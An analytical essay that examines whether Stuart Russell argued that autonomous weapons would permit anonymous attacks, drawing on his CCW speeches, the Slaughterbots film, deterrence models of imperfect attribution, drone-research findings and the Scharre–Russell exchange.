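# Stuart Russell's claim that autonomous weapons would allow anonymous attacks

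## What Russell said about anonymous attacks

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the leading textbook on artificial intelligence. He also campaigns for a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. In January 2019 he told a committee of the Dutch parliament that such weapons would be "unattributable", meaning that nobody would be able to tell who had sent them. Others have built an argument on this claim that goes further than Russell did. They argue that if nobody can identify an attacker, nobody can punish him. Deterrence then weakens, because it depends on attackers expecting a punishment that outweighs the gain, and governments or armed groups find force easier to use.

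The autonomy at issue is modest. Russell (2022) compared it to that of a chess program. People write the program and press "start", and the program then chooses moves in positions its writers never saw. An autonomous weapon similarly chooses its targets from what its camera picks up after launch. The definition excludes remotely piloted drones, which a person steers over a communication link, and pre-programmed drones, which fly to coordinates that somebody chose beforehand.

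Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms judged excessively injurious or indiscriminate. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the treaty's 128 member states again failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

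Delegates at these talks often confuse attribution with accountability. Attribution means establishing who launched or ordered an attack, while accountability concerns who must answer for it, legally or morally. If a government announces that it sent a swarm (many drones that coordinate with one another) against a barracks and the swarm hit a wedding instead, the attacker is known, but lawyers can still argue for years over the responsibility of the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer. If a drone kills a minister and no one claims the attack, whoever sent it is guilty of murder, but the police don't know who that is. South Africa came close to merging the two concepts at the CCW in 2017, when it argued that autonomy would make it harder to "attribute accountability" by obscuring the chain of command (Acheson 2017, *Confronting reality*). Russell kept them apart and took quite different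 views of them.

### The Geneva addresses of 2015 and 2017

Russell first spoke to the CCW on 13 April 2015, on a technical panel. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015) shows that the panel also included Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who would become one of his main critics. Mark Gubrud, a campaigner who addressed the same meeting, described Russell's talk in The New Atlantis (2015). Russell spoke mostly about feasibility. He told the diplomats that computers already matched people at recognising faces and a thousand categories of object, and flew aircraft better than people did. A small drone could carry little firepower, he said, but a gram of shaped explosive would go through a skull. He then complained that the whole discussion focused on weapons of the next few years. He said delegates should ask "what is the end point of the arms race", and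 whether humanity would want to reach it.

Gubrud's blog post doesn't mention attribution. That alone is weak evidence, but Russell's own recollection of the speech, written seven years later and at greater length, doesn't mention it either. By his account, he had concluded that appeals to morality and honour would not move the governments that mattered, since each distrusted the morality and honour of all the others, so he set out to appeal to national self-interest. One would expect a warning about anonymous attacks here, because few things should worry a government more than an attacker it cannot identify. Russell instead argued from the number of weapons that could be used at once. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, could kill a person at close range, and a shipping container might hold a million of them. Because no person has to supervise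 any single weapon, all million could attack at once, and the result would be "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction".

Russell's case rests on scalability, a term from computer science. A service is scalable if a thousand times as much hardware can do a thousand times as much work without a thousand times as many staff. Autonomous drones are scalable by definition, unlike remotely piloted drones that each need a pilot. Russell therefore treats mass killing as a logical consequence of autonomy and not as one possible misuse among others. The idea had appeared in a headline by January 2016, when Russell (2016) asked in *Robots in war* whether robots would be the next weapons of mass destruction.

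Russell's second CCW address, on 13 November 2017, is known from a summary by Acheson, who was reporting on the talks for a disarmament group. In her paraphrase, he argued that autonomous weapons should count as weapons of mass destruction because they would be "cheap, indiscriminate, and easily proliferated". Fourteen months later, in the Netherlands, he used the phrase "cheap, effective, unattributable, and easily proliferated". He may have said "unattributable" in Geneva too and Acheson left it out, but neither her account nor Gubrud's supports crediting him with the word at either CCW meeting.

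Attribution came up in the discussion after the 2017 panel, when Sweden asked whether anyone could verify a ban. Russell and Gary Marcus, a New York University professor and fellow panelist, replied that governments could do so with industry's help, much as they verify the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to Acheson, both added that once the weapons were in use, it would be harder to verify or attribute their misuse, for example if somebody overrode the algorithms and changed the original mission. This is the closest Russell came in Geneva to his later claim, but it is much more limited. He said attribution would be harder, but not that it would be impossible, and the example concerns tampering, where investigators who trace a weapon to its owner may still not know who redirected it.

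### The film

*Slaughterbots*, a film of nearly eight minutes, came out the same week and has probably done more than any speech to establish the idea of the anonymous drone attack among the public. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against autonomous weapons, paid for it. Its makers released it on the eve of the CCW meeting, and campaigners screened it at a side event there, according to ICT4Peace's *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

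The short film *Slaughterbots* has two storylines. In one, the head of an arms company presents a palm-sized drone on stage, in the style of a product launch. The drone has face recognition and an explosive charge, and it blows open a mannequin's skull. The Drive's *Slaughterbots Short Film Warns of the Dangers of Weaponized Drones* quotes the executive's pitch to customers: "Take out your enemy, virtually risk-free". The other storyline follows the killings that come after. Drones hunt down US senators, and the authorities have no clear lead or motive. Then students die at universities in several countries. Russell later summed up this half of the plot as "a series of unattributed atrocities".

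Anonymity drives the story, but it is less clear whether it was part of Russell's message. When Crowder (2017) interviewed him for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that December, Russell said that he had written a one-page treatment, that not much of it remained in the script, and that the idea for the sales pitch "came entirely from the production company". The salesman's promise of a risk-free attack is therefore poor evidence of Russell's own views. Asked whether he shared the character's confidence that nothing could stop the drones, Russell answered that of course the man would say that, though he knew of no effective countermeasure himself. "Risk-free" is also ambiguous, since it might mean that no one will retaliate, or only that the buyer will lose no soldiers.

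Russell said he wanted the film to show that autonomy alone is enough to make a weapon one of mass destruction, "because you can launch as many as you want". He did not mention attribution in the interview. *'Slaughterbots' Video Depicts a Dystopian Future of Autonomous Killer Drones* quotes part of his closing commentary to the film. In that part, he warns of devastation "to our security and our freedom" but again does not mention attribution. Scharre called the scenario "very much science fiction" in an op-ed that his think tank, CNAS (2017), excerpted.

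One remark Russell made to Crowder fits poorly with the anonymity argument. He said that anyone making weapons in small quantities might as well pilot them, because human pilots would do better with a few dozen drones and autonomy becomes necessary only at tens of thousands. Yet a few dozen drones, or even one, would be enough for an assassination that nobody claims. If he was right about small numbers, autonomy adds most to very large attacks, which are also the hardest to imagine anyone preparing unnoticed.

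### The pledge and the Dutch remarks

The first text to carry both Russell's name and an explicit claim about attribution is a pledge he signed with many others. The Future of Life Institute, which had funded the film, announced the pledge in July 2018. Its signatories promised neither to take part in nor to support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals, including Russell, had signed by then, according to the institute's press release (Future of Life Institute, 2018). The *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (Future of Life Institute, 2018) warns that by "removing the risk, attributability, and difficulty of taking human lives" these weapons could become powerful instruments of violence and oppression, especially when combined with surveillance.

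This does more than describe the weapons. Risk, attributability and difficulty ordinarily restrain killers, and the signatories expect more violence without those restraints. They do not mention deterrence, however, and the references to oppression and surveillance suggest a government hunting its opponents at least as much as one state attacking another. They treat accountability separately, as a moral objection to machines taking lives for which "others – or nobody – will be culpable". Russell signed the text, but so did thousands of others, and signing a text is weaker evidence of a person's own reasoning than writing one.

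Russell used the word "unattributable" in *Remarks on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems to the Tweede Kamer* (2019), addressed to the foreign affairs committee of the Dutch lower house and dated 21 January 2019. *Stuart Russell Gives Invited Talk to Netherlands Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2019), a notice of the same date from his research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, instead names the ministry as host and identifies the ability to scale with few operators as the danger he stressed. Russell told the committee that he would follow the outline of his two CCW addresses, though "unattributable" may well have been new wording.

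The claim occurs once, in the section on weapons of mass destruction. Russell estimates that a single container truck or cargo aircraft could carry about a million lethal weapons, which would need two or three human operators instead of two or three million. The weapons could hunt people through towns and follow them indoors. Russell expects them to be "cheap, effective, unattributable, and easily proliferated" once the major powers begin mass production and the weapons are for sale on the arms market. He then turns to their advantages over nuclear weapons: they leave property intact, and an occupier can use them to kill only those who might resist.

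Russell gives no reason for the word "unattributable". One possible reason is that there would be no traceable control link between weapon and operator. The rest of his sentence hints at a different one, that if anybody can buy a weapon, identifying the weapon does little to identify its user. This second reading would tie anonymity more to the arms trade than to autonomy, and it would apply to many weapons already on sale. It fits a comment he made two years later, when he compared the problem to tracing mortar fire.

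Russell addressed accountability briefly, telling the committee that some people had raised the issue but that in his view it was "not a particular difficulty". He argued that if an autonomous weapon carries out an illegal attack, either the operator could reasonably have predicted it and is directly culpable, or the operator could not have predicted it and was negligent to launch the weapon at all. This argument requires an operator who can be identified. If the attack really were unattributable, the operator would still be liable in principle, but nobody could be held to account. Russell makes this argument within a page or so of his claim about anonymous attacks and does not discuss how the two are related.

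In the same passage, Russell says that nuclear weapons have a hard "threshold", which no country has crossed since 1945, whereas attacks with autonomous weapons could grow smoothly from 100 casualties to 1,000, then 10,000, then 100,000. He means that there is no obvious stopping point once the killing has begun. The anonymity argument concerns a different threshold, the point at which a government or group judges an attack worth the expected consequences. A conflict might escalate in the way he describes even if each side knew who the other was.

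### How much of the argument is his

These statements all suggest that scalability is Russell's main argument. In the Dutch remarks, the only sentence in bold is about scalability, and Russell includes it in his definition of autonomy by asking whether the number of attacks can grow independently of the number of people dispatching the weapons. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (February 2021), he called it "the real concern". Attribution came up only towards the end, in a round of quick questions. Kallenborn, a researcher on drone swarms and terrorism, answered first, and Russell commented only after the interviewer asked whether he had anything to add. He agreed that tracing was "a really hard problem" but pointed out that other weapons shared it. His 2022 article covers the common objections to autonomous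 weapons, including hacking, accidental escalation, the accountability gap and military honour, but mentions anonymous attacks only when describing the film's plot.

Russell did say that attackers might go unidentified. He presented this as a matter of degree in 2017 and 2021, and stated it without qualification in 2019. He did not say in any of these speeches, articles or interviews that this would weaken deterrence, so none of them sets out the full argument from anonymity to more frequent attacks. He was also cautious about the idea that autonomous weapons make it easier to resort to force. When the podcast interviewer suggested that machines would lower the barrier to conflict because no soldiers would come home in coffins, Russell agreed that they make conflict easier to enter but thought it "too simplistic" to leave the matter there. The interviewer's point concerned casualties, not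 anonymity.

Others supplied the missing parts of the argument, mostly separately. The foreword to a United Nations collection of papers on autonomous weapons lists "novel challenges for attribution and accountability" among the legal problems and lower barriers to the use of force among the security problems, but it doesn't derive either from the other. At the CCW in November 2017, Brazil and Pakistan, among other states, warned of a lower threshold for using force. Pakistan came closest to connecting the parts. According to Acheson's summary, its delegation argued that with no human involved in the attack, states would resort to force more readily and carry out more targeted killings and clandestine operations.

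## The case that anonymity would make force easier to use

Russell supplied much of the material for the argument's first claim, that autonomous weapons would hide whoever launched them. The second claim, that hidden attackers would attack more often, is deterrence theory. Economists thinking about hackers have given that claim its most careful treatment.

### How autonomy might hide an attacker

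A remotely piloted drone exchanges radio signals with its pilot, and a defender who intercepts them may be able to locate the pilot. An autonomous weapon can fly without that link. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022), an article for the World Economic Forum, Russell wrote that communication links "can be jammed or traced", so weapons that do without them might make assassination from a distance a greater danger. This suggests a possible reason for the word "unattributable", which he had left unexplained three years earlier. But he doesn't say how much of the added danger comes from the weapons being harder to stop because they can't be jammed, and how much from attacks being harder to attribute because the weapons can't be traced. Assassination was also an exception to his usual view that autonomy adds little when the weapons are few.

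Pre-programmed drones can also fly without a link, but they are little use against a target whose location the attacker doesn't know in advance. The argument based on the lack of a link is therefore strongest for attacks on individuals, who move around.

An uncrewed aircraft also has no pilot for the enemy to capture. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American aircraft and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, and the dispute that followed led to the cancellation of a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and a US Air Force reserve officer, told MIT News in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone. He said the Soviets would have been too embarrassed to admit the intrusion, and the Americans would have ignored it. In this scenario Moscow would still have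 known whose aircraft it was, but the Americans would have gained deniability because the aircraft had no pilot. A remotely piloted drone would have given them that as well.

Fewer people need to know about an autonomous attack. The scalability that worries Russell makes secrecy easier, since each pilot an attacker can do without is someone who might have talked, defected or been captured. But people still have to build, buy and ship the weapons, and a million weapons would involve many people. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, add that an army with few soldiers at the front can more easily hide war crimes from its own public and civilian leaders.

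The last reason is that autonomous weapons could be widely traded. In the Future of Life Institute's 2021 podcast, Russell predicted that if factories mass-produced them, buyers would get them "by the boatload" from the same markets that sell Kalashnikovs, of which he said 75 million were in private hands. Investigators who identified a weapon would then know only who made it. He pointed out that a mortar bomb made in Vietnam was not necessarily fired by the Vietnamese. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, writing for Lawfare, cite data showing that 40 states used drones in 2023, up from 16 in 2018, and that the number of non-state groups launching drone attacks rose from six to 91. However, neither the arms trade nor the spread of drones depends on the weapons being autonomous.

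### A simple condition for deterrence

A government can deter an attack by showing that it will probably fail or by threatening unacceptable consequences, according to a scheme reproduced in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Anonymity undermines only the threat of consequences, because a net or gun that stops drones works equally well whoever sent them.

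A short formula captures the threat. Let *a* be the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, *r* the chance that the victim then punishes him, *C* the cost of the punishment to the attacker and *B* his gain from the attack. Deterrence holds when

*a* × *r* × *C* > *B*.

Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 25 if punished. If *a* and *r* are both 0.9, his expected loss is 20.25, about twice the gain, and he does not attack. If his chance of being found out drops to 0.3, the expected loss drops to 6.75 and he attacks. The same drop in the other chance would have the same effect. A government that knows who attacked it but lacks the evidence to persuade its allies, or the nerve to respond, deters no better than one that does not know. Deniability can therefore help an attacker even when nobody believes the denial, because it can still make punishment less likely.

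With these numbers, deterrence holds even with a fair amount of anonymity. If *r* stays at 0.9, *a* can fall to about 0.45 before an attack becomes worthwhile. In practice the two tend to fall together, because a victim who is unsure of the culprit will hesitate to punish. If only *a* drops to 0.6, the expected punishment is 13.5 and deterrence holds, but if doubt also lowers *r* to 0.6, the expected punishment is 9 and deterrence fails. All four quantities are the attacker's own estimates, so someone who wrongly believes that his drones are untraceable will attack as readily as someone who is right.

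The victim could restore deterrence by threatening a harsher punishment. If *a* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.9, the punishment would have to harm the attacker by more than about 37. But the victim would then be threatening more violence while being less sure whom to punish.

### When there are several suspects

In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) start from the same observation, that the expected penalty falls as correct attribution becomes less likely, and then consider the other possible attackers. They had cyberattacks in mind, and open with a Pentagon official's remark that a missile, unlike a computer virus, "comes with a return address". The argument about anonymous drones is that they would be hard to trace, as a virus is.

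Their model has one defender and any number of potential attackers. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack, and he decides whether to take it. The defender does not see what he did, only a signal. The signal may suggest an attack when there was none (a false alarm), fail to reveal a real one (a detection failure) or point to the wrong party (misidentification). She then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom. Retaliating brings her some benefit, but hitting an innocent party also does her a greater harm. How certain she must be before she retaliates therefore depends on the size of the benefit relative to that harm. If the benefit is a quarter of the harm, she must be more than 75% certain.

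The attacker's calculation differs from the simple formula in that he weighs how much an attack *raises* his risk of retaliation. If the defender is likely to punish him over a false alarm even if he doesn't attack, attacking adds less to that risk.

The main result is that attackers can hide behind one another. As Wolitzky told MIT News, in *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, "Imperfect attribution makes deterrence multilateral." If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects him more after every incident and suspects the others less. The others then run less risk, so they attack more often too. When Russian military hackers disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics, they used North Korean internet addresses, and North Korea was a plausible culprit because of its record. In an extension of the model, one attacker can imitate the rest, and he prefers to imitate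 those who are already aggressive and easy to identify.

Baliga and colleagues construct two examples in which the defender learns more about attacks but suffers more of them. Better information does help if it reduces false alarms, or if it catches more attacks without making it harder to tell who was behind them. But for deterrence, even overlooking an attack is better than noticing it and being too unsure to punish the real culprit, because such cases make the evidence against everyone else less clear.

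In one example, Iran faces Israel and Saudi Arabia, and needs to be more than 75% certain who attacked before it retaliates. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, but it never mistakes an Israeli attack for a Saudi one. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi. When an attack looks Saudi, Iran is no longer certain enough to retaliate, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, so as Saudi attacks increase, Iran also becomes less certain that the attacks that look Israeli really are. In the end Iran never retaliates, and both countries attack at every opportunity.

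In the other example, the only suspect is North Korea and the defender is the United States. The United States sees suspicious traffic in three quarters of real attacks and in a quarter of quiet periods. North Korea attacks with probability 1/4, and the United States retaliates against two thirds of the warnings. An attack thus raises North Korea's risk of retaliation from one in six to one in two, and the difference, one third, equals what it gains by attacking. American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it in a quarter of attacks. The code identifies North Korea as the attacker in those cases, but it makes the remaining warnings less convincing, because the analysts wonder why the code is missing. The United States retaliates against only one third of such warnings, and the probability of an attack rises to 1/3. The arithmetic in both examples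 is right, but the authors chose the numbers to prove that the effect is possible, not to estimate how common it is.

A government can do better by committing in advance to a retaliation policy. In the model, it should promise to retaliate more after some signals, especially the clearest, but may benefit from retaliating less when the evidence is especially ambiguous. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) let the defender advertise its ability to strike back. They found equilibria in which this deters an attacker even though attribution remains imperfect.

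The mathematics does not depend on computers, and Baliga and colleagues also mention conventional cases, such as the soldiers without insignia who entered Ukraine in March 2014 while Russia denied involvement. With drones, however, detection would be less of a problem. A victim can miss a computer worm for a year, as Iran did with Stuxnet, but is unlikely to miss an explosion. The main danger is therefore misidentifying the attacker, and this is where the spread of drones matters most. If dozens of groups own the same type of drone and one is notorious for using it, victims may blame that group for attacks by the others. The model therefore supports the anonymity argument better than the simple formula does, since one hidden attacker can embolden the others, but it does not measure how hard drones are to trace.

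### What "lowering the threshold" can mean

People who say that autonomous weapons lower the threshold for using force may mean that attackers would have less fear of punishment, but the most common argument is that attackers would lose fewer of their own soldiers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that replacing soldiers with machines reduces the attacker's casualties in an offensive war and so makes the war less politically damaging. They expect more low-intensity conflicts between equally matched countries, which could grow into larger ones, and less protest at home against wars of aggression when one side is much stronger. This argument doesn't require anonymity, and they also expect weaker countries to respond with terrorism and assassination, which assumes that the victims know whom to blame. Horowitz (2016) notes in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that artillery and crewed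 aircraft raised similar fears.

The smooth rise in casualties that Russell described to the Dutch committee is another version of the argument that doesn't depend on anonymity. According to the economist Thomas Schelling, thresholds "distinguish new activity from more of the same activity". A first nuclear explosion plainly crosses such a threshold, but using a thousandth drone does not.

When the interviewer put the casualty version of the argument to Russell and Kallenborn in the 2021 podcast, neither fully accepted it. Kallenborn said he had "never found" such arguments "overly persuasive". He admitted that this was mostly intuition, but he mentioned a recent study in which states had tended to use drones with more care, and he thought military planners were well aware of the dangers of deliberate escalation. He made an exception for accidents, where planners lose control.

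Russell answered with the example of American drones over parts of Pakistan, where he said the United States would never have sent troops. The drones had therefore brought it into a conflict that it would otherwise have stayed out of. Yet several years of operations had not led to a major escalation, because the Pakistani government unofficially tolerated them. In other circumstances, the same attacks might have provoked a direct response against the American homeland. He added that a government using such weapons can raise or lower the level of violence without much trouble at home, whereas it can hardly be seen to retreat after losing soldiers. He found talk of a lower threshold "too simplistic" because war is a continuum, not either on or off. The drones in his example were remotely piloted and it was clear who had sent them, so the example supports the argument from casualties but is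 not evidence for or against the argument from anonymity.

### Research on drones and the readiness to use force

Researchers have since gathered evidence on the casualty version of the argument. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reviews studies in which American presidents, security officials and the public were all more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft. For his own study, Lin-Greenberg recruited national security professionals for war games in which they planned a response after an enemy shot down an American military aircraft. The games were identical except that the aircraft was randomly assigned to be either crewed or a drone. Players responded with more restraint when they had lost a drone, and survey experiments on military officers supported the finding.

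Events in 2015 followed the same pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. Governments seem to care less about losing money than about losing lives. After Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million, President Trump stressed that nobody had been in it.

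*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) combines the war games with surveys, archival work and historical case studies. Lin-Greenberg concludes that military drones, which about 100 countries now have, make leaders more willing to act. Schleusener, reviewing the book in *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, quotes Lin-Greenberg's warning that drones "can lower the threshold for dispatching forces" and his forecast of "more but milder conflicts". This is close to what Russell said about Pakistan.

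The reassuring part of that forecast may not carry over to anonymous attacks. Lin-Greenberg's players held back because they had lost only a machine. An unclaimed assassination kills someone, and if the side that was attacked holds back, it will be because it doesn't know whom to retaliate against.

Most of this work compares drones with crewed aircraft, and less of it studies autonomy itself. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans, varying the weapons' degree of autonomy. They measured support for using force, trust in the weapons, and how much people blamed the operator when a mistake killed civilians. These are the reactions of people on the attacking side, who know who sent the weapon.

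RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, uses game theory to model a confrontation between two major powers over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, reducing the economic cost of war or increasing the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is guaranteed. None of them requires the attacker to be anonymous. In a separate test, robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a military intervention, and moral arguments had the most influence.

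## Defence analysts' objections and the replies

Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, published a rebuttal less than six weeks after *Slaughterbots* went online. He agreed with Russell that the technology existed. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he granted that the film worked well as propaganda but said it "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), an opinion piece supporting him, quotes the four assumptions he objected to: that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defences exist, that governments can't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful".

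None of the four objections is about attribution. Scharre disputed the scale of the killing, and if he is right, massacres like the film's won't happen, anonymous or not. But a single unclaimed assassination requires neither mass production nor large-scale coordination, so it could happen even if he is right about both.

### The exchange between Scharre and Russell's group

In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), Russell agreed that mass production is the main obstacle. He had estimated in 2017 that a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would take less than two years. An analyst writing for Lawfare thought that $10 million would be enough to put such drones into production. But Scharre doubted that governments would want them in such numbers. Russell's later testimony to a House of Lords committee gives Scharre some support. According to the UK Parliament's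 *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Russell said that progress had been slow, partly because officials feared breaking the laws of war and partly because the most talented AI researchers refused to work on such weapons.

Scharre wrote that chicken wire would stop the film's drones, and he later told Breaking Defense that jamming, microwaves, nets and bullets all work against small drones. He expected more investment in countermeasures as the threat grew. Russell doubted that these defences would be enough. He told Crowder that the US Navy had a laser that could shoot down one fairly large drone at a time, that manufacturers could harden drones against electromagnetic pulses, and that defensive swarms would have to be in place beforehand almost everywhere someone might attack. Choussat (2026) still sees limits to counter-drone technology. Jamming is also less useful against a weapon that has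 no control link, and chicken wire may protect a building but does little for a minister walking to her car. Kallenborn pointed out in the Future of Life Institute's podcast that guards who shoot down 19 of 20 drones have still failed if the last one kills the head of state.

Scharre's view of the terrorist threat was more mixed than his list suggests. He thought governments could keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, but could no more stop them from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons than from driving cars into crowds. Russell doubts that governments can keep even the military-grade weapons from them. He uses the term "sole ownership fallacy" for the assumption that only one's own forces and their allies will have a new weapon. His example is the Kargu, a Turkish attack drone whose maker advertised autonomous attacks and face recognition. According to UN findings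 that Russell cites, non-state groups received Kargus, and fighters used them in Libya in 2020 despite an arms embargo. Turkey's ambassador told the Geneva talks in 2023 that the Kargu had never been autonomous, but Russell had kept copies of the original advertisements.

Kallenborn partly agreed with Scharre about what terrorist groups can manage. He cited Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. By some estimates it had resources of around a billion dollars, yet its attempts to make botulinum toxin failed so badly that a member who fell into a vat of it was unharmed. Russell answered that no company sells biological weapons, whereas several already sell autonomous ones, so a group could buy them without being good at making them.

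Russell formally replied to Scharre in January 2018, in an article with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. The four still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction. They said Scharre's doubts about a ban were inconsistent with the historical record, and called it "wishful thinking" to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer.

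Scharre's rejoinder, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), narrowed the disagreement. He cited two recent attacks by armed groups, one on a Russian air base in Syria using 13 homemade drones and one on a tanker in the Red Sea using three remote-controlled boats. He predicted more such attacks, larger and more autonomous, and eventually true swarms. But he doubted that armed groups could ever kill on a scale that justified the term "weapons of mass destruction". In the opening of the piece, which CNAS (2018) reprinted, he remarked that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about how institutions will respond. The dispute remained centred on mass destruction. Most of the objections relevant to attribution came from elsewhere, several of them from Russell himself.

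### What fallen drones reveal

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn argued that governments should classify armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction. But when the podcast's interviewer asked about attribution, he said that an attack by many drones creates "some really great opportunities" for investigators, because quite a few drones will fall, and experts can examine how they work and where they came from.

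The more drones an attacker sends, the more likely he is to leave evidence. Russell told Crowder that such a weapon would need to be only 90% reliable, and that even 50% would do. For a rough estimate, suppose that each drone has a one in ten chance of failing in a way that leaves something useful behind, and that the failures are independent. An assassin who sends one drone has a 90% chance of leaving no such evidence. If he sends 20, the chance that at least one leaves evidence is 88%, and an attack with 10,000 would leave about a thousand drones with useful evidence. A thousand drones are much more likely than one to include a readable serial number or intact memory, although identical drones would duplicate some of each other's evidence. The nets and jammers that Scharre recommends would bring down more drones for investigators to examine.

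However, investigators can learn about a drone from its wreckage without necessarily learning who launched it. Kallenborn conceded this, saying that if he were a terrorist, he would launch from the back of a pickup truck and drive off before the drone arrived, so the police would have to look well beyond the drone. He had also seen reports, though he wasn't certain they were true, that Turkish personnel had flown Azerbaijan's drones in its war with Armenia. In a case like that, proving who owned a drone would not show who had operated it.

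Russell replied with his comparison to mortar bombs, which reveal only their maker. This is a fair answer to Kallenborn, but it weakens Russell's own claim. If both kinds of weapon raise the "same basic issue", as he said, then the arms market makes the attacker hard to find, not autonomy. He could have pointed out that a mortar has to be within a few miles of its target and that radar can trace a bomb's path back to where it was fired, whereas a drone can come from further away and by a roundabout route. But pre-programmed drones can do that too.

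### One drone or a million

In 2022 Russell wrote that small numbers of home-made autonomous weapons "would not present a very different threat" from small numbers of piloted ones. He expected either kind to raise the deaths in a terrorist atrocity from two figures to three. In 2023 he repeated to the UK Parliament committee his view that autonomy has no particular advantage in small attacks. If he is right, most small drone attacks will be about as traceable as they are now.

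His exception was assassination, where he thought the lack of a traceable link might matter. The two positions are compatible, because a pilot is more likely to hit the target but an autonomous weapon hides the attacker better. A group that plans to claim responsibility will prefer the pilot. Somebody who needs to stay unknown may accept a lower chance of success, and that chance rises as the software improves. In the podcast, Russell called the risk of assassination "very real". He pointed out that bodyguards check buildings and lines of sight around a public appearance, while an attacker with an autonomous weapon could be five miles away.

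Such an attacker may not need to buy a weapon either. Russell said that three good graduate students, perhaps with help from a couple of roboticists, could spend six to eight weeks building a drone that would find a particular ambassador inside the UN building and deliver a package to him. If the drone were made from consumer parts, there would be no arms manufacturer's sales records that might identify the culprit, though the parts may still be traceable. Russell also sees no obvious way to stop people from making such weapons in small numbers. His proposed treaty would therefore do least to prevent the small-scale attacks in which anonymity is most plausible.

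A very large attack is harder to hide. Somebody has to run the factories, obtain the components and provide the money, and intelligence services can watch for all of this. Transport might be the easiest part to hide, if a million drones really fit in one shipping container. People are harder to hide because they may inform on the group. Kallenborn mentioned an al-Qaeda member who testified against the organisation about a bombing in Kenya because it had refused to pay for his wife's caesarean.

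Russell relies on the difficulty of secret manufacture when he argues that governments could enforce a ban. He told the UK Parliament committee that large-scale manufacture would be very hard to conceal if it were illegal, and that he didn't think Islamic State could have set up a factory producing millions of the weapons. In the podcast he added that the Syrian government had needed several shell companies to obtain materials for its chemical weapons. But if inspectors can find a secret factory before an attack, investigators have a good chance of finding it afterwards and identifying who built the swarm.

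Russell answers that without a ban, nobody would need to build the swarm in secret, because factories would sell openly to anyone who could pay. As in his Dutch remarks, he is predicting what would happen in an unregulated arms trade. Even in such a market, few customers could afford a million drones, and anyone buying them in small lots would have to deal with many sellers.

### The controls Russell proposes

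Russell wants a ban to cover physical weapons and not software, because he thinks software will inevitably spread. He would also regulate civilian drones, which people could convert into weapons. His model is the Chemical Weapons Convention. A chemical company that receives an order for 500 tons of a precursor has to find out who the customer is, and he told Crowder that drone makers should likewise verify their customers and report large orders. He added that governments should use their intelligence services to spot anyone stockpiling components or building an assembly line.

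Other measures would be built into the weapons. Geofencing would keep a drone inside a permitted area, such as the country where its owner bought it, and a kill switch would allow someone to disable it. Russell would also require a physical gap between the onboard computer and the firing circuits, so that armies could not make piloted weapons autonomous with a software update. Inspectors could compare the number of weapons with the number of control stations, since an army with a hundred million drones and five control stations would not be planning to have people fly them.

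Russell presents these measures as a way to prevent mass attacks, but some would also help with attribution. If manufacturers kept records of their customers, a serial number on a fallen drone could lead investigators to the buyer as well as the factory, which would partly answer his own point about mortars. Geofencing and kill switches would help less, and he admits that attackers can defeat any computer security measure.

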